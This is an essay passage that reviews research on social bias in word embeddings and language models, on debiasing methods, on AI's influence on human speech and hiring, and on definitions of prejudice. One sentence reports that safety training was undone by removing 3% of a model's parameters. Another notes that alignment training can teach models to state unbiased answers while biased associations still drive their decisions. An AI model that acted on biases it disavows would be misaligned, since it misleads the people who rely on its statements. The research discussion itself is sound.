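If "bias" means any regularity in how people use words, then "bias is meaning" is close to true by definition for a system that learns meaning from use. But Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also say that fighting prejudice in the representation will "necessarily hurt meaning and accuracy". That is true only if no prejudice can be separated from the useful regularities around it, which is a much stronger claim. A dictionary is made up of definitions, but an editor can delete an insulting one without making the others less accurate.

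Bryson's own blog post has a counterexample. People associate the right hand with good and the left with bad, although almost nobody in Europe has believed this for centuries. A system could lose that association and still distinguish left from right. It might interpret some old texts less well, but that loss would be small and specific.

The draft distinguishes the two senses of "bias" when it says that "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought". Its argument goes too far with the word "necessarily". Bolukbasi and colleagues' edit hardly changed the scores on standard benchmarks, so how much an edit reduces performance has to be measured.

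More recent evidence supports a weaker version of the premise, that models learn stereotypes and language together. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 snapshots of language models at different points in training. Using pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, they measured how often a model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. In a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of initial training, around the time the model acquired basic language skills.

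Yahia and colleagues also looked at the training text. For each pair of sentences, they calculated how much more often the stereotyped words occurred together than they would by chance, and compared this with the same figure for the alternative. These figures had no relationship to the model's preferences before training, but had a consistent positive correlation with them from about step 2,000 onward.

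This is good evidence that stereotypes come from the same learning process as grammar and vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the stereotypes have to stay. Yahia and colleagues want developers to intervene during the initial training, because later training leaves most of the bias in place. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues draw the opposite practical conclusion.

### When a system should notice the difference

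The claim that the same association can be harmful in one task and necessary in another has held up better. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 gave higher scores to models that treated all groups alike. They then wrote 16,000 questions, half of which have a right answer that depends on a difference between groups. One asks whether a baseball cap or a hijab is the headgear that a clothing store with a no-headwear rule may forbid at a job interview. US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so a system would have to consider religion to work out that the answer is the cap.

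Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on the older tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognizing real differences. After that instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was.

These results support awareness but pose a problem for Bryson's explicit layer. "Be unbiased" is an explicit instruction about conduct, and it produced the kind of blindness that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues objected to in edited embeddings. When Wang and colleagues instead prompted models to identify differences, the models also identified some that didn't exist. The researchers doubt that any single prompt can make a model take group membership into account only when it matters. Instructions would have to be specific to the task, as the 2016 argument recommends,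 so somebody would have to write them for every task.

Some of the new questions have no factual answer. One asks whether there should be more effort to increase the representation of Black Americans among management analysts, and "yes" is scored as correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people with other values may prefer other questions. Someone who opposes affirmative action could consider the "blind" answer to the management analyst question correct, so the headgear question is stronger evidence for awareness.

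### Two layers in one network

In 2016, perception and action were fairly easy to separate. A developer downloaded a table of word vectors and wrote a separate program that used it. A modern language model uses the same parameters to interpret a question and produce the answer, so there may be no separate place to put rules about conduct.

At first sight, research on toxic language suggests that later training leaves what a model has learned in place. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The model produced less toxic text afterward, but its parameters had barely changed, including those that promote toxic words.

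Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, then looked for the source of the improvement in four models. The neurons most closely tied to toxic language accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of it. The rest came from small changes spread across the network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved toward it, for a net improvement. So a model can keep what it learned and behave differently, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues hoped, but nobody can read this kind of correction the way they can read Bryson's rules. The experiments were about toxicity, though, and training against stereotypes might work differently.

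Written reasoning is a closer match for an explicit layer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a word test based on the IAT. A model receives a list of career and family words and assigns each one to a name such as Ben or Julia. The score is

share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

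so full agreement with the stereotype gives 1, its exact reverse gives −1, and an even split gives 0. Apsel and Jones tested 15 stereotypes, with and without a step in which the model reasons before it answers.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

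Reasoning didn't reduce associations that have nothing to do with social groups. For example, "cause" and "restore" are neutral words, but people mostly use "cause" about bad things and "restore" about good things. The result fits the two-layer picture well, since the models kept ordinary associations and corrected only the social ones. But this pattern appeared in only two of the four rows, and the GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. A task that assigns words to names is also much easier to recognize as a test of stereotypes than a pile of résumés.

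In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first asked a model whether group membership should matter in a situation, then asked it for a decision based on that answer. They gave ten models the value questions from Wang and colleagues' test. In 28 of 40 comparisons, this two-step procedure was the best of five methods at recognizing cases where groups should be treated differently.

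That measure leaves out cases where groups should be treated the same, so a model can improve its score by answering "different" more often, and many did. On every test, Llama-3-8B answered that group membership mattered in at least 98.9% of situations, when the correct share was half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models still used a mental shortcut, but in the step before the decision instead of in the decision itself.

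They also replaced the models' first answers with the correct ones. This improved the decisions on two of the four tests and made little difference on the other two. One model sometimes did as well or better with answers that were deliberately wrong. If perception and action were separate stages, with action depending on perception, correcting perception should have improved action. The distinction still helps describe what an engineer wants to change, but it is a poor description of how these models work.

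Karvonen and Marks use a repair that doesn't fit on either side. They remove race and gender from a model's internal values while it screens résumés, which blinds the model to both, but only for that task. The parameters stay unchanged, so the same model can still answer a historian's question about who worked as a nurse. This avoids most of the 2016 objections to editing, which apply mainly to a permanent edit that affects every use, and much less to a temporary one made for a single decision.

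### Making a model more aware of race

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared awareness of race with blindness to it more directly. Llama 3 models were asked to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Models that had been through alignment training were more likely than the originals to pair "black" with the negative word. In this task, the trained models tended to represent "black" and "white" as colors, not races. The researchers suggest that nothing triggered the safety training as a result.

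Sun and colleagues then made a model with 8 billion parameters more aware of race. At first it chose the stereotyped pairing 97.3% of the time, where random pairing would give 50%. Replacing its internal values for "black" and "white" with values from a sentence that was clearly about race brought this down to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms brought it down to 42.4%. When they applied this training to the whole network, the model failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time on a separate set of questions, up from 0.7%. Limiting the change to the early layers kept this to 3.7%.

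This is the best experimental support for the slogan "awareness is better than blindness", because adding information about race reduced the bias. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses a related method, which strengthens the neurons that respond when a model has to recognize a biased opinion. However, Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. "Black" and "white" are also colors, and many revolvers are black, so part of what they measured may have been about color. Their result also doesn't refute Karvonen and Marks, who reduced bias in hiring by removing information about race. Which approach works better may depend on whether awareness of race reliably leads the model to treat it with care.

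### If the explicit layer fails

A system that relies on an explicit layer to correct its conduct keeps all of its stereotypes, so they can affect its decisions at full strength if the layer fails. Editing can also fail, when a proxy reveals what the edit removed, but the system may then have less prejudice left to act on.

Explicit safeguards sometimes fail, as instructions against discrimination did in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic hiring tests. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wei and colleagues undid a model's safety training by removing 3% of its parameters. This matters most for models anyone can download, because the developer can't stop users from removing the safeguards.

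Caliskan-Islam and colleagues saw part of this danger, warning that prejudice could do more harm in a machine than in a child, because children also get instruction and good examples as they grow up. They also recommended choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible. This is sensible, but it changes what the system learns, so it conflicts with their objection to altering a system's perception. A developer who takes the risk of failure seriously will probably want some correction to both what the system learns and how it acts, at least for decisions about jobs or loans.

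### What changed before publication

The version published in *Science* in April 2017 is more cautious than the draft. Caliskan and colleagues dropped "necessarily" from the title, along with the sentence "bias is meaning" and the whole section on awareness and blindness. They had been skeptical of Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, but in the published paper they call their own work "complementary" to it. They keep only a technical reservation, which is that the method needs an algebraic formula for each bias and some kinds may not have one.

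They kept the prediction that a system which learns enough language to use it will also learn historical associations, some of them objectionable. They still recommend handling this through "the explicit characterization of acceptable behavior". One way they mention is to impose a mathematical definition of non-discrimination on decisions. The other is Bryson's two layers, a modular system in which explicit rules of conduct supplement what the system has learned.

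They don't explain the changes, though a shorter format may account for some of them. Bryson, at least, still held the stronger view. In her questions and answers from the same month, she wrote that "Bias is how we know anything at all." Still, the published version is easier to defend because it recommends correcting conduct without claiming that every edit to a representation must damage meaning.

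### Registries, audits and incentives

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), a July commentary by two researchers at Harvard and one in industry, presents a new version of this position. The researchers write that they "lack the naivety to simply demand that models be debiased". Attempts to rid people of bias completely have failed. The task may be easier with machines, but the researchers don't expect any simple method to succeed. Organizations have made more progress by admitting that their decisions are biased and fixing how they make them.

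Marin-Llobet and colleagues focus on conduct because they don't think anyone can count on removing stereotypes. Unlike the 2016 argument, theirs doesn't defend stereotypes as part of meaning, and they would presumably be glad to see them gone. They also don't think cleaner training data would be enough, because models often exaggerate the biases in their data and sometimes develop new ones. In one experiment they cite, models became biased toward or against invented groups whose members were equally qualified.

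They are also wary of alignment training, the method most like teaching a system how to behave. They warn that it teaches a model to state the unbiased answer while the biased association still drives its decisions. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites earlier experiments to the same effect. "Correcting conduct" is therefore ambiguous. A chatbot's statements about women and its ranking of female applicants are both conduct, and training can improve the statements without improving the ranking.

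Having a person check the decisions may not help either. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite a hiring experiment in which people working with a moderately biased AI system adopted its racial preferences almost exactly. They resisted only when the bias was extreme.

The first proposal is a public registry that records each model's biases and whether they get better or worse in later versions. Independent auditors would run a shared set of indirect tests for gaps between a model's statements and its behavior, and the registry would record the results. Besides race and gender, the tests would cover other biases, such as judging people's character from their faces. Auditors would also have access to versions of the model from different stages of training, so they could find out which stage introduced a bias.

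Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that a registry without consequences would be "a mere academic exercise", so they suggest four kinds of incentive, each borrowed from another industry.

| Industry | Existing practice | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Home appliances | Efficiency standards tighten step by step | New models may not be more biased than earlier ones |
| Drugs | Regulators limit who may take a drug with serious side effects | Highly biased models may not be used for high-stakes decisions |
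| Cars | Inefficient cars attract a tax | A tax rises with a model's bias and its sales or use |
| Construction | Makers of faulty materials share liability with builders | Developers share liability with users, and bear more if they hid a bias |

Lehr owns shares in Cangrade, a company that works on debiasing machine learning models. The three say Cangrade did not fund the commentary and is not expected to profit from it.

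An audit can find patterns that a simple filter misses, because it compares many decisions instead of judging each one alone. It also doesn't require agreement about where perception ends and action begins. The drug rule looks the most practical of the four incentives, because a regulator could test a model on the specific decision it will make, such as screening résumés.

The appliance rule and the tax are harder to apply, because both require an overall measure of how biased a model is. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging their eight tests, since each reflects different values. Biases can also run in opposite directions. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in favor of Black applicants, while a study that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite found harsher judgments of people who write in African American English. If a model had both biases, averaging them could make it look fair.

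## Whether AI makers may change how people speak

Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a registry that would measure bias in AI models so that regulators could press companies to reduce it. Ten years earlier, Bryson had suggested measuring bias to help people deliberately change their own culture. Her July 28, 2016, blog post, "Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?", responded to Bolukbasi and colleagues' proposal to edit word embeddings.

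### Bryson's three worries

People absorb language from what they hear and read, so Bryson thought that enough examples of "good" usage from a machine might change how people talk and, to some extent, how they think. She accepted that the change could be for the better. But the new meanings would not come directly from any human culture, so somebody would have to choose them. Language has mostly changed through fashion and necessity, although academics, newspaper editors, textbook publishers and the Académie française, France's official language authority, have also changed it on purpose. Bryson asked whether people want technology companies to set the new norms, and whether the law would regulate them.

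She also worried that the edit would affect people without their noticing, and described it as a source of "injected subliminal cultural change". And she thought a machine that doesn't use words as people do would be harder to understand. This might help everybody tell that a machine was speaking, but in critical situations it might be better for the machine to be as clear as possible.

The worry about understanding is the weakest of the three. Bolukbasi and colleagues' edit left most of what the embedding had learned unchanged, and people would easily understand a machine for which "nurse" is equally close to "he" and "she". Secrecy is a more serious problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues published their method, but someone using a search engine built on the edited vectors would have no way of knowing that the vectors had been edited.

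How much this matters depends on whether anyone can change a language on purpose and whether a machine's wording affects how its users speak.

### The Swedish pronoun "hen"

Official backing doesn't guarantee that a reform will work. The Académie française has not managed to stop French speakers from borrowing English words. The Swedish pronoun "hen", which can replace "he" or "she" or refer to someone who is neither, eventually did much better. Hardly anyone noticed when the linguist Rolf Dunås suggested it in a newspaper in 1966. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* (2025) traces its breakthrough to 2012, when a children's book used "hen" for its main character, and the publishers and a feminist linguist wrote an article in favor of the word. They had planned the book and the article together. Much of the debate that followed was hostile, but it made Swedish speakers aware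 of the pronoun.

The Swedish gender-neutral pronoun "hen" appeared in one large newspaper once in 2010, 9 times in 2011 and 113 times in 2012, according to *Introducing a gender-neutral pronoun in a natural gender language* (Gustafsson Sendén, Bäck and Lindqvist, 2015). The Swedish Language Council cautiously accepted it in 2013, and the Swedish Academy added it to its glossary in 2015. Public authorities may use it but don't have to. *What do they mean?*, a review of research on pronouns, notes that attitudes to "hen" changed faster than behavior. But *Beyond She and He* (2025) describes wide acceptance and a dramatic rise in use, especially among younger people. Readers slow down slightly on the words after "hen" but still understand the text, which is another reason not to worry much that new usage will make an AI system hard to follow.

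So people can change a language on purpose. In *Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality*, Tavits and Pérez (2019) ran three online experiments with 3,393 Swedish adults to test whether the new word also changes what people think. In the first two, they randomly assigned each participant to use "han" (he), "hon" (she) or "hen" to describe a drawing of an androgynous figure walking a dog. Participants then continued a story about meeting someone who wanted to run for political office, and gave that person a first name.

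People who had written "hen" were more likely than those who had written "han" to choose a name that wasn't male. The effect was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, on the scale of a probit statistical model. If half of the "han" group had chosen such a name, an effect of 0.25 would mean that about 60% of the "hen" group did. "Hon" had more than twice the effect of "hen" in the second, larger experiment.

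People who chose a name that wasn't male also tended to show more support for women in politics and warmer feelings toward gay and transgender people. The evidence for this second step is weaker because the experiments randomly assigned pronouns but not the gender of the imagined candidate, and people who already supported women in politics may have been more likely to imagine a woman. The effect on opinion was also small. Multiplying the two steps in the larger experiment suggests that writing "hen" raised the preference for women in politics by about 0.7 percentage points.

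Perhaps people who had to write "hen" guessed the study's purpose and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The third experiment tested this by asking people for the first names that came to mind when they heard a pronoun, and giving half of them only 15 seconds. The time limit made no significant difference, so the effect is probably automatic. But Tavits and Pérez measured it within a single survey, and nobody knows how long it lasts. Swedish women had also made great gains in public life during the decades when almost nobody used "hen". O'Reilly's *De-biasing language*, an opinion piece, argues that the influence mainly runs the other way, and that language will change once people treat each other fairly.

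For an earlier study, *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality* (2019), the same two researchers interviewed 1,200 people who speak both Estonian and Russian, and assigned the language of each interview. People expressed more liberal views on gender equality in Estonian, which has no grammatical gender, than in Russian. The researchers found some evidence that the effect weakened when they drew attention to social norms about acceptable behavior. If so, language influences people most when they aren't thinking about it, which supports Bryson's concern about hidden changes.

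### Whether anyone controls meaning

Philosophers call the deliberate improvement of concepts "conceptual engineering". Astronomers did it when they adopted a concept of "planet" that excludes Pluto, and activists did it when they argued that the concept of rape should include assault by a spouse. The philosopher Herman Cappelen argued in *Fixing Language* (2018) that nobody has much control over this process.

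Cappelen defends the argument against critics in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*. It starts from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Some of those facts are historical, such as how a word was first applied and how speakers passed it on. Nobody can change that history, and much of it is unknowable. Meaning also depends on patterns of use. Speakers use a single English word billions of times over a long period, and no one has significant control over the overall pattern. Even someone who knew all these facts would not know how they combine to produce a meaning. Cappelen nevertheless thinks people should keep trying to improve concepts.

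Rudolph, Shech and Tamir reply in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* (2024) that debiasing a language model can change a concept's prototype, the typical example that comes to mind, without changing what the word refers to. "Nurse" already refers to men and women, but many people picture a woman. If a chatbot's stories included more male nurses, its readers might picture a man more often, and the word would still refer to the same people.

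This is a good reply, because Cappelen's argument concerns reference, while the stereotypes at issue are mostly in prototypes. The experiments with "hen" also measured what came to mind. But one part of Cappelen's argument applies to prototypes too, since they also depend on countless uses that nobody directs. An AI company supplies far more of those uses than any individual writer, which gives it influence, although it may not be able to predict the result.

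In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2021) point out that some institutions already have a lot of control over the concepts people use. The World Health Organization, for example, publishes a classification of diseases that doctors and insurers around the world rely on. Outside such specialized areas, they want people's concepts to remain difficult to change. They argue that somebody will eventually abuse a power to change them, even if its first holders use it well. They also argue that democracy requires the consent of the governed, which means little if a government or corporation can shape the concepts people use to judge whether power is legitimate.

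Their most relevant example comes from Victor Klemperer, who recorded how the Nazis changed the German language. For 12 years, newspapers, radio and schoolbooks increasingly applied the word "heroism" only to military bravery, and young people went on using it that way after the war without realizing it. In Rudolph and colleagues' terms, the Nazis had changed the word's prototype by repetition, without needing to redefine it.

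A critic might object that existing concepts oppress people, so making them hard to change protects the oppression. Queloz and Bieber answer that the powerful would probably take over any new means of control and use it to prevent change. This is a strong argument against creating such a power, but it is less useful once a few chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people, because their makers then have some of that power whether or not they use it against stereotypes.

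### From "delve" to "mug"

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked in human speech for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. Their updated study covers 737,083 hours of podcast episodes up to April 2026. They used a classifier to select unscripted conversation, so that they wouldn't count speakers reading out chatbot-written text. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed a similar trend before its release in November 2022.

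Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate (uncertainty range 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words ChatGPT most strongly prefers, 28 became more common and 8 became less common. In sports podcasts, "delve" declined slightly, which is plausible if sports commentators have less contact with chatbot text.

Use of "delve" then fell, and by the end of the study it was 15% below the estimate for science and technology. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word after the media identified it as typical of AI. OpenAI's later models also no longer used it unusually often. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected. OpenAI influenced how people spoke but had little control over the result, which fits Cappelen's account.

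*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted speech, found a moderate rise in AI-associated words but no significant rise in "delve". It concludes that nobody can say for certain that AI caused the changes, because there is no world without language models to compare with. Language models may have picked up words that were already spreading. Yakura and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates. They found almost no rise at those dates in the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, so the timing points to ChatGPT, at least for this set of podcasts.

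They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secretly been told to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 players noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment covered a single session with native English speakers, but it is the best evidence that Bryson was right about secrecy. A company could change some of the words people choose without their knowing.

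But saying "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't change anyone's opinion of mugs. Bryson's larger claim holds only if stereotypes spread the same way word choices do. In *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, Caliskan and Lewis call this the causal embedding hypothesis, the idea that people pick up stereotypes from which words occur together, even if nobody states the stereotype. When asked to draw a scientist, about 60% of kindergartners and 80% of high school students draw a man. They may have learned this from patterns in language, or they may have learned it from television or from meeting scientists. Caliskan and Lewis think people's biases almost certainly shape language as well, and note that few researchers had tested the hypothesis directly.

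### Following a model's racial preferences

There is stronger evidence that AI changes people's judgments, at least while they are using it. It comes mainly from the hiring experiment that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 US adults choose applicants for 16 jobs. Each round gave people four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Four of the applicants were equally qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, so the researchers could discard rounds in which someone wasn't paying attention. Because people had to pick three, they almost always favored one group, and the researchers recorded which.

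Each person made one choice without help and three with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had simulated. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real models ranked résumés. They also reversed it to see whether people would follow a preference against the usual stereotype. The results for the eight high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, were as follows.

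| Recommendations | Share favoring White applicants | Chance that people favored White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favor of White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Always in favor of White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately in favor of other applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Always in favor of other applicants | 0% | 9% |

People had no racial preference without the AI system, but they mostly followed its recommendations even when it always favored one racial group. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor were 44.6% less likely to favor White applicants for these jobs when the system always recommended non-White applicants. So telling people to be critical of AI may not protect them from its bias.

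The participants were not professional recruiters and had no stake in the outcome. They may also have deferred to the system without changing their minds about any group, and Wilson and colleagues didn't test whether the preferences lasted. But people followed the reversed bias about as closely as the familiar one. An AI maker could therefore move decisions away from a stereotype as easily as toward it, which is a reason both to hope that debiasing would help and to care who is in charge of it.

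Half of the participants took an Implicit Association Test before the hiring task, which is probably the closest anyone has come to testing Bryson's alternative of showing people their biases. The University of Washington's news release *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that taking the test first reduced bias by 13%. The paper states the result more cautiously. Task order had a significant overall effect that depended on the status of the job, but no individual comparison between groups was significant.

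### Leaving the model alone

A company that leaves its model unedited still affects culture, because the model repeats old usage to a very large audience and often exaggerates it. This complicates Bryson's contrast between editing and letting human culture change itself. Zhao and colleagues, in a 2017 study cited by Rudolph and colleagues, examined a collection of images in which cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men. A model trained on the images increased the gap to 68%. Even someone who was content with the stereotypes in the data would have had to correct the model to match them.

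The effects may also accumulate through the loop in which a model's output influences the next model's training data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out that people's decisions, as well as their writing, can feed this loop. Yakura and colleagues add that developers can no longer treat human speech as a record of how people would talk without AI. Researchers have evidence for separate parts of the loop, but none of these studies followed a stereotype through the whole loop.

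Chatbot developers already shape what their models say by choosing the training text and the answers that alignment training rewards. Rudolph and colleagues quote rules that one developer gave its raters, including a ban on stereotypes and other harmful generalizations about groups. Dropping that rule would also be a decision about language.

This defeats the idea that a company can stay out of the matter by doing nothing, but it answers Bryson's worry about secrecy less well. A model's repetition of old stereotypes is just as hard to notice as an edit, so neither editing a model nor leaving it alone is open by default. But a company can tell people what it has edited, while nobody can list everything a model absorbed from its training text. The decline of "delve" suggests that people can reject a machine's habits once they hear about them, but Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that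 distrust alone isn't enough. Disclosure rules could therefore help without solving the problem.

The argument is even weaker on authority. An AI company's inability to be neutral doesn't give it the right to set everyone's norms, just as a school's need for some history textbook doesn't entitle the publisher to decide what children learn about history. Ordinary usage comes from millions of writers, though some groups have always had more influence than others, while one company can apply an edit to all its system's conversations at once. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network of speakers and found that one committed source at its center changed usage far more than an equally committed speaker elsewhere, even among speakers who never had contact with the source. The editors and textbook publishers in Bryson's post also had influence, but there were more of them, and they often disagreed.

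Queloz and Bieber suggest three checks on this kind of power. It should be limited to one domain, those who use it should be open about what they are doing, and others should be able to hold them accountable, for instance by voting them out. An edit that hides race from a model only while it screens résumés, like Karvonen and Marks's, satisfies the first check. A rule about stereotypes that covers every conversation with a general-purpose chatbot does not. Because the chatbot's users also can't vote the company out, the rule needs some other source of legitimacy, such as public consultation.

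The further an edit departs from existing usage, the more a company needs the kind of permission that Bryson asked about. If a model exaggerates the link between women and cooking, reducing it to the level in the data requires people to accept very little that they haven't already said themselves, whereas removing or reversing the link sets a new norm.

Her own proposal avoids most of these problems, because people who see measurements of bias can still decide for themselves. Rudolph and colleagues mention one example, a 2018 study by Garg and colleagues that used word embeddings and US census data to trace how stereotypes of women and ethnic minorities changed over the 20th century. But measuring bias doesn't change a model, which will keep reproducing the old associations. Caliskan, who wrote the 2017 paper with Bryson and also worked on the hiring experiment, now wants both measurement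 and changes to the models. She told the University of Washington that people have agency, but that she doesn't want to "place all the responsibility on people using AI", because the scientists who build these systems know the risks.

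## What makes an association a prejudice

Measuring and editing bias both start with a list of associations to look for. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers which words were stereotyped, and Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from psychology experiments. Neither method shows what is wrong with the listed associations. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have variously suggested that a prejudice is an error, a source of harm, something a society has decided to change, or a departure from a proper standard.

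### Prejudice as an error

*The Origins of Prejudice* quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport's classic 1954 definition of ethnic prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". Allport counted a wrong guess about a group as a prejudice only if the person wouldn't give it up when shown new evidence.

In *On Prejudice*, Vinten (2025) defends this view with an example that the philosopher Miranda Fricker borrowed from Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming community and believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking. Every abstract thinker he has met is a man, and men wrote all the books of abstract thought in the local library, so his belief is an honest mistake. Then he goes to university and studies alongside women who are good at abstract thinking. If he doesn't change his mind, his belief is a prejudice.

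Endre Begby rejects this test in the book *Prejudice* (2021) and defines a prejudice as a negatively charged stereotype about a group, however people came to believe it. Solomon's belief is probably a generalization like "ducks lay eggs" rather than a claim that every woman is worse than every man. People rightly go on believing that ducks lay eggs after they see one that doesn't, so a few clever classmates don't refute his belief, though Begby accepts that enough of them eventually would. In *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), a post on a Cardiff University blog, Begby adds that many people learn prejudices from their families and schools. They have to rely on such sources for most of what they know, so it is unclear what else they should have believed.

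Vinten draws on a reply by M. Giulia Napolitano, who distinguishes two kinds of general claim. "American barns are red" is a rough statistic, true because many of them are red. "Sea turtles are long-lived" is about the nature of turtles, and it is true even though many die young, because a turtle that escapes predators and boats can live for a very long time. Napolitano thinks prejudices are like the claim about turtles. A sexist belief attributes some failing to women's nature, whereas "Women earn less than men" is a statistic that people need to know if they want to change it. Solomon can therefore learn from more than his classmates. Once he finds out that universities long excluded women, he has a better explanation for the books in his library.

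Another of Vinten's examples, from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, also supports the error test. One person believes that men are more violent than women because of solid evidence. Another believes it out of dislike for men and has never looked at the evidence, and a third refuses to believe it whatever the evidence. Most people would call the last two prejudiced. Under Begby's definition, however, the first person seems to count as prejudiced and the third does not.

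The error test is harder to apply to a word embedding. A high cosine similarity between "nurse" and "she" could reflect the claim that most nurses are women or the claim that women are natural caregivers, and nobody can say whether the association is an error without first deciding which claim it stands for. Allport's condition about new evidence doesn't help either. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that companies often switch off a system's learning once a product is in use. Every association in it is then closed to new evidence, including harmless ones such as the association between flowers and pleasant words.

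### Prejudice as a harmful bias

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues define prejudice by its harm. This definition easily separates the association with flowers from the one with African American names, since only the second could keep someone from getting a job interview. They conclude that no algorithm could remove prejudice by itself, because somebody has to know the society and its ethical problems. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, imagine a model with an age bias that does good: it offers flu shots to older adults before younger ones. Ignoring age would be unfair to the people most at risk.

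Harm alone is too broad a test, however. Allport concluded that the hostile view most Americans had of Nazi leaders during the Second World War wasn't a prejudice, because Americans had ample evidence of what the Nazis were doing. The view certainly harmed the Nazis, so a defender of the harm test would have to say that only unjust harm counts, and then explain what makes a harm unjust.

The publisher of a general-purpose embedding also can't apply the harm test in time, because the publisher would have to edit the embedding before knowing how customers will use it.

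One advantage of focusing on harm when judging software is that nobody has to prove carelessness. McKenna's *Prejudice*, a review of Begby's book, describes the book's example of automated risk scores in criminal sentencing. Courts may have good reason to use the scores, since human judgment is far less reliable. But the results are unjust, because white offenders are more likely than Black offenders to get lenient sentences. Begby separates blame from liability, so people can owe a remedy for a wrong even if they could not have known better.

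### Prejudice as something a society wants to change

In her April 2017 blog post, Bryson suggested that stereotypes may be real regularities that a society has decided to change. She offered this as a hypothesis about stereotypes, not a definition of prejudice, but it can serve as a test of whether an association is a prejudice. It separates the association of nurses with women from the equally accurate association of nurses with hospitals, which nobody wants to change. It also fits the history of women's careers, because most women did work at home before people decided that they shouldn't have to.

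But if a prejudice exists only once society has decided against it, contempt that nearly everyone shares isn't a prejudice yet. The first people to call it prejudiced when universities excluded women would have been wrong, because their society hadn't decided against the exclusion. Most people would say they were right. The test also gives no answer when a society is divided, or when two societies that use the same software have decided differently.

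### Prejudice as a departure from a standard

Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* (2022) defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The definition covers both a weighted coin, which departs from the standard of a fair coin, and a referee who favors one team, departing from a norm of impartiality. Calling something biased in this sense is a criticism in the referee's case but not the coin's. The neutral sense of the word is older. Ghosh and Wilson note that "bias" entered English through the game of bowls, where an unevenly weighted ball rolls in a curve.

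The reviewer objects that some systematic departures aren't biases. Someone may make the same mistake in long division every time, and a referee who misunderstands a rule may penalize both teams equally often. These people are incompetent, but they don't favor anyone. Kelly replies to the long division example that the definition is meant to capture the important idea behind the word and may differ from ordinary usage at the margins.

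Deciding which standard applies is harder for an AI developer. Suppose a model learns accurately from text that mentions too few female doctors. Kelly counts beliefs based on misleading evidence as biased, because they depart from the truth. The reviewer disagrees, arguing that people who once followed their evidence and believed that the sun went around the earth were wrong but not biased. The model is therefore biased by Kelly's standard but not by the reviewer's, since it learned correctly from flawed text.

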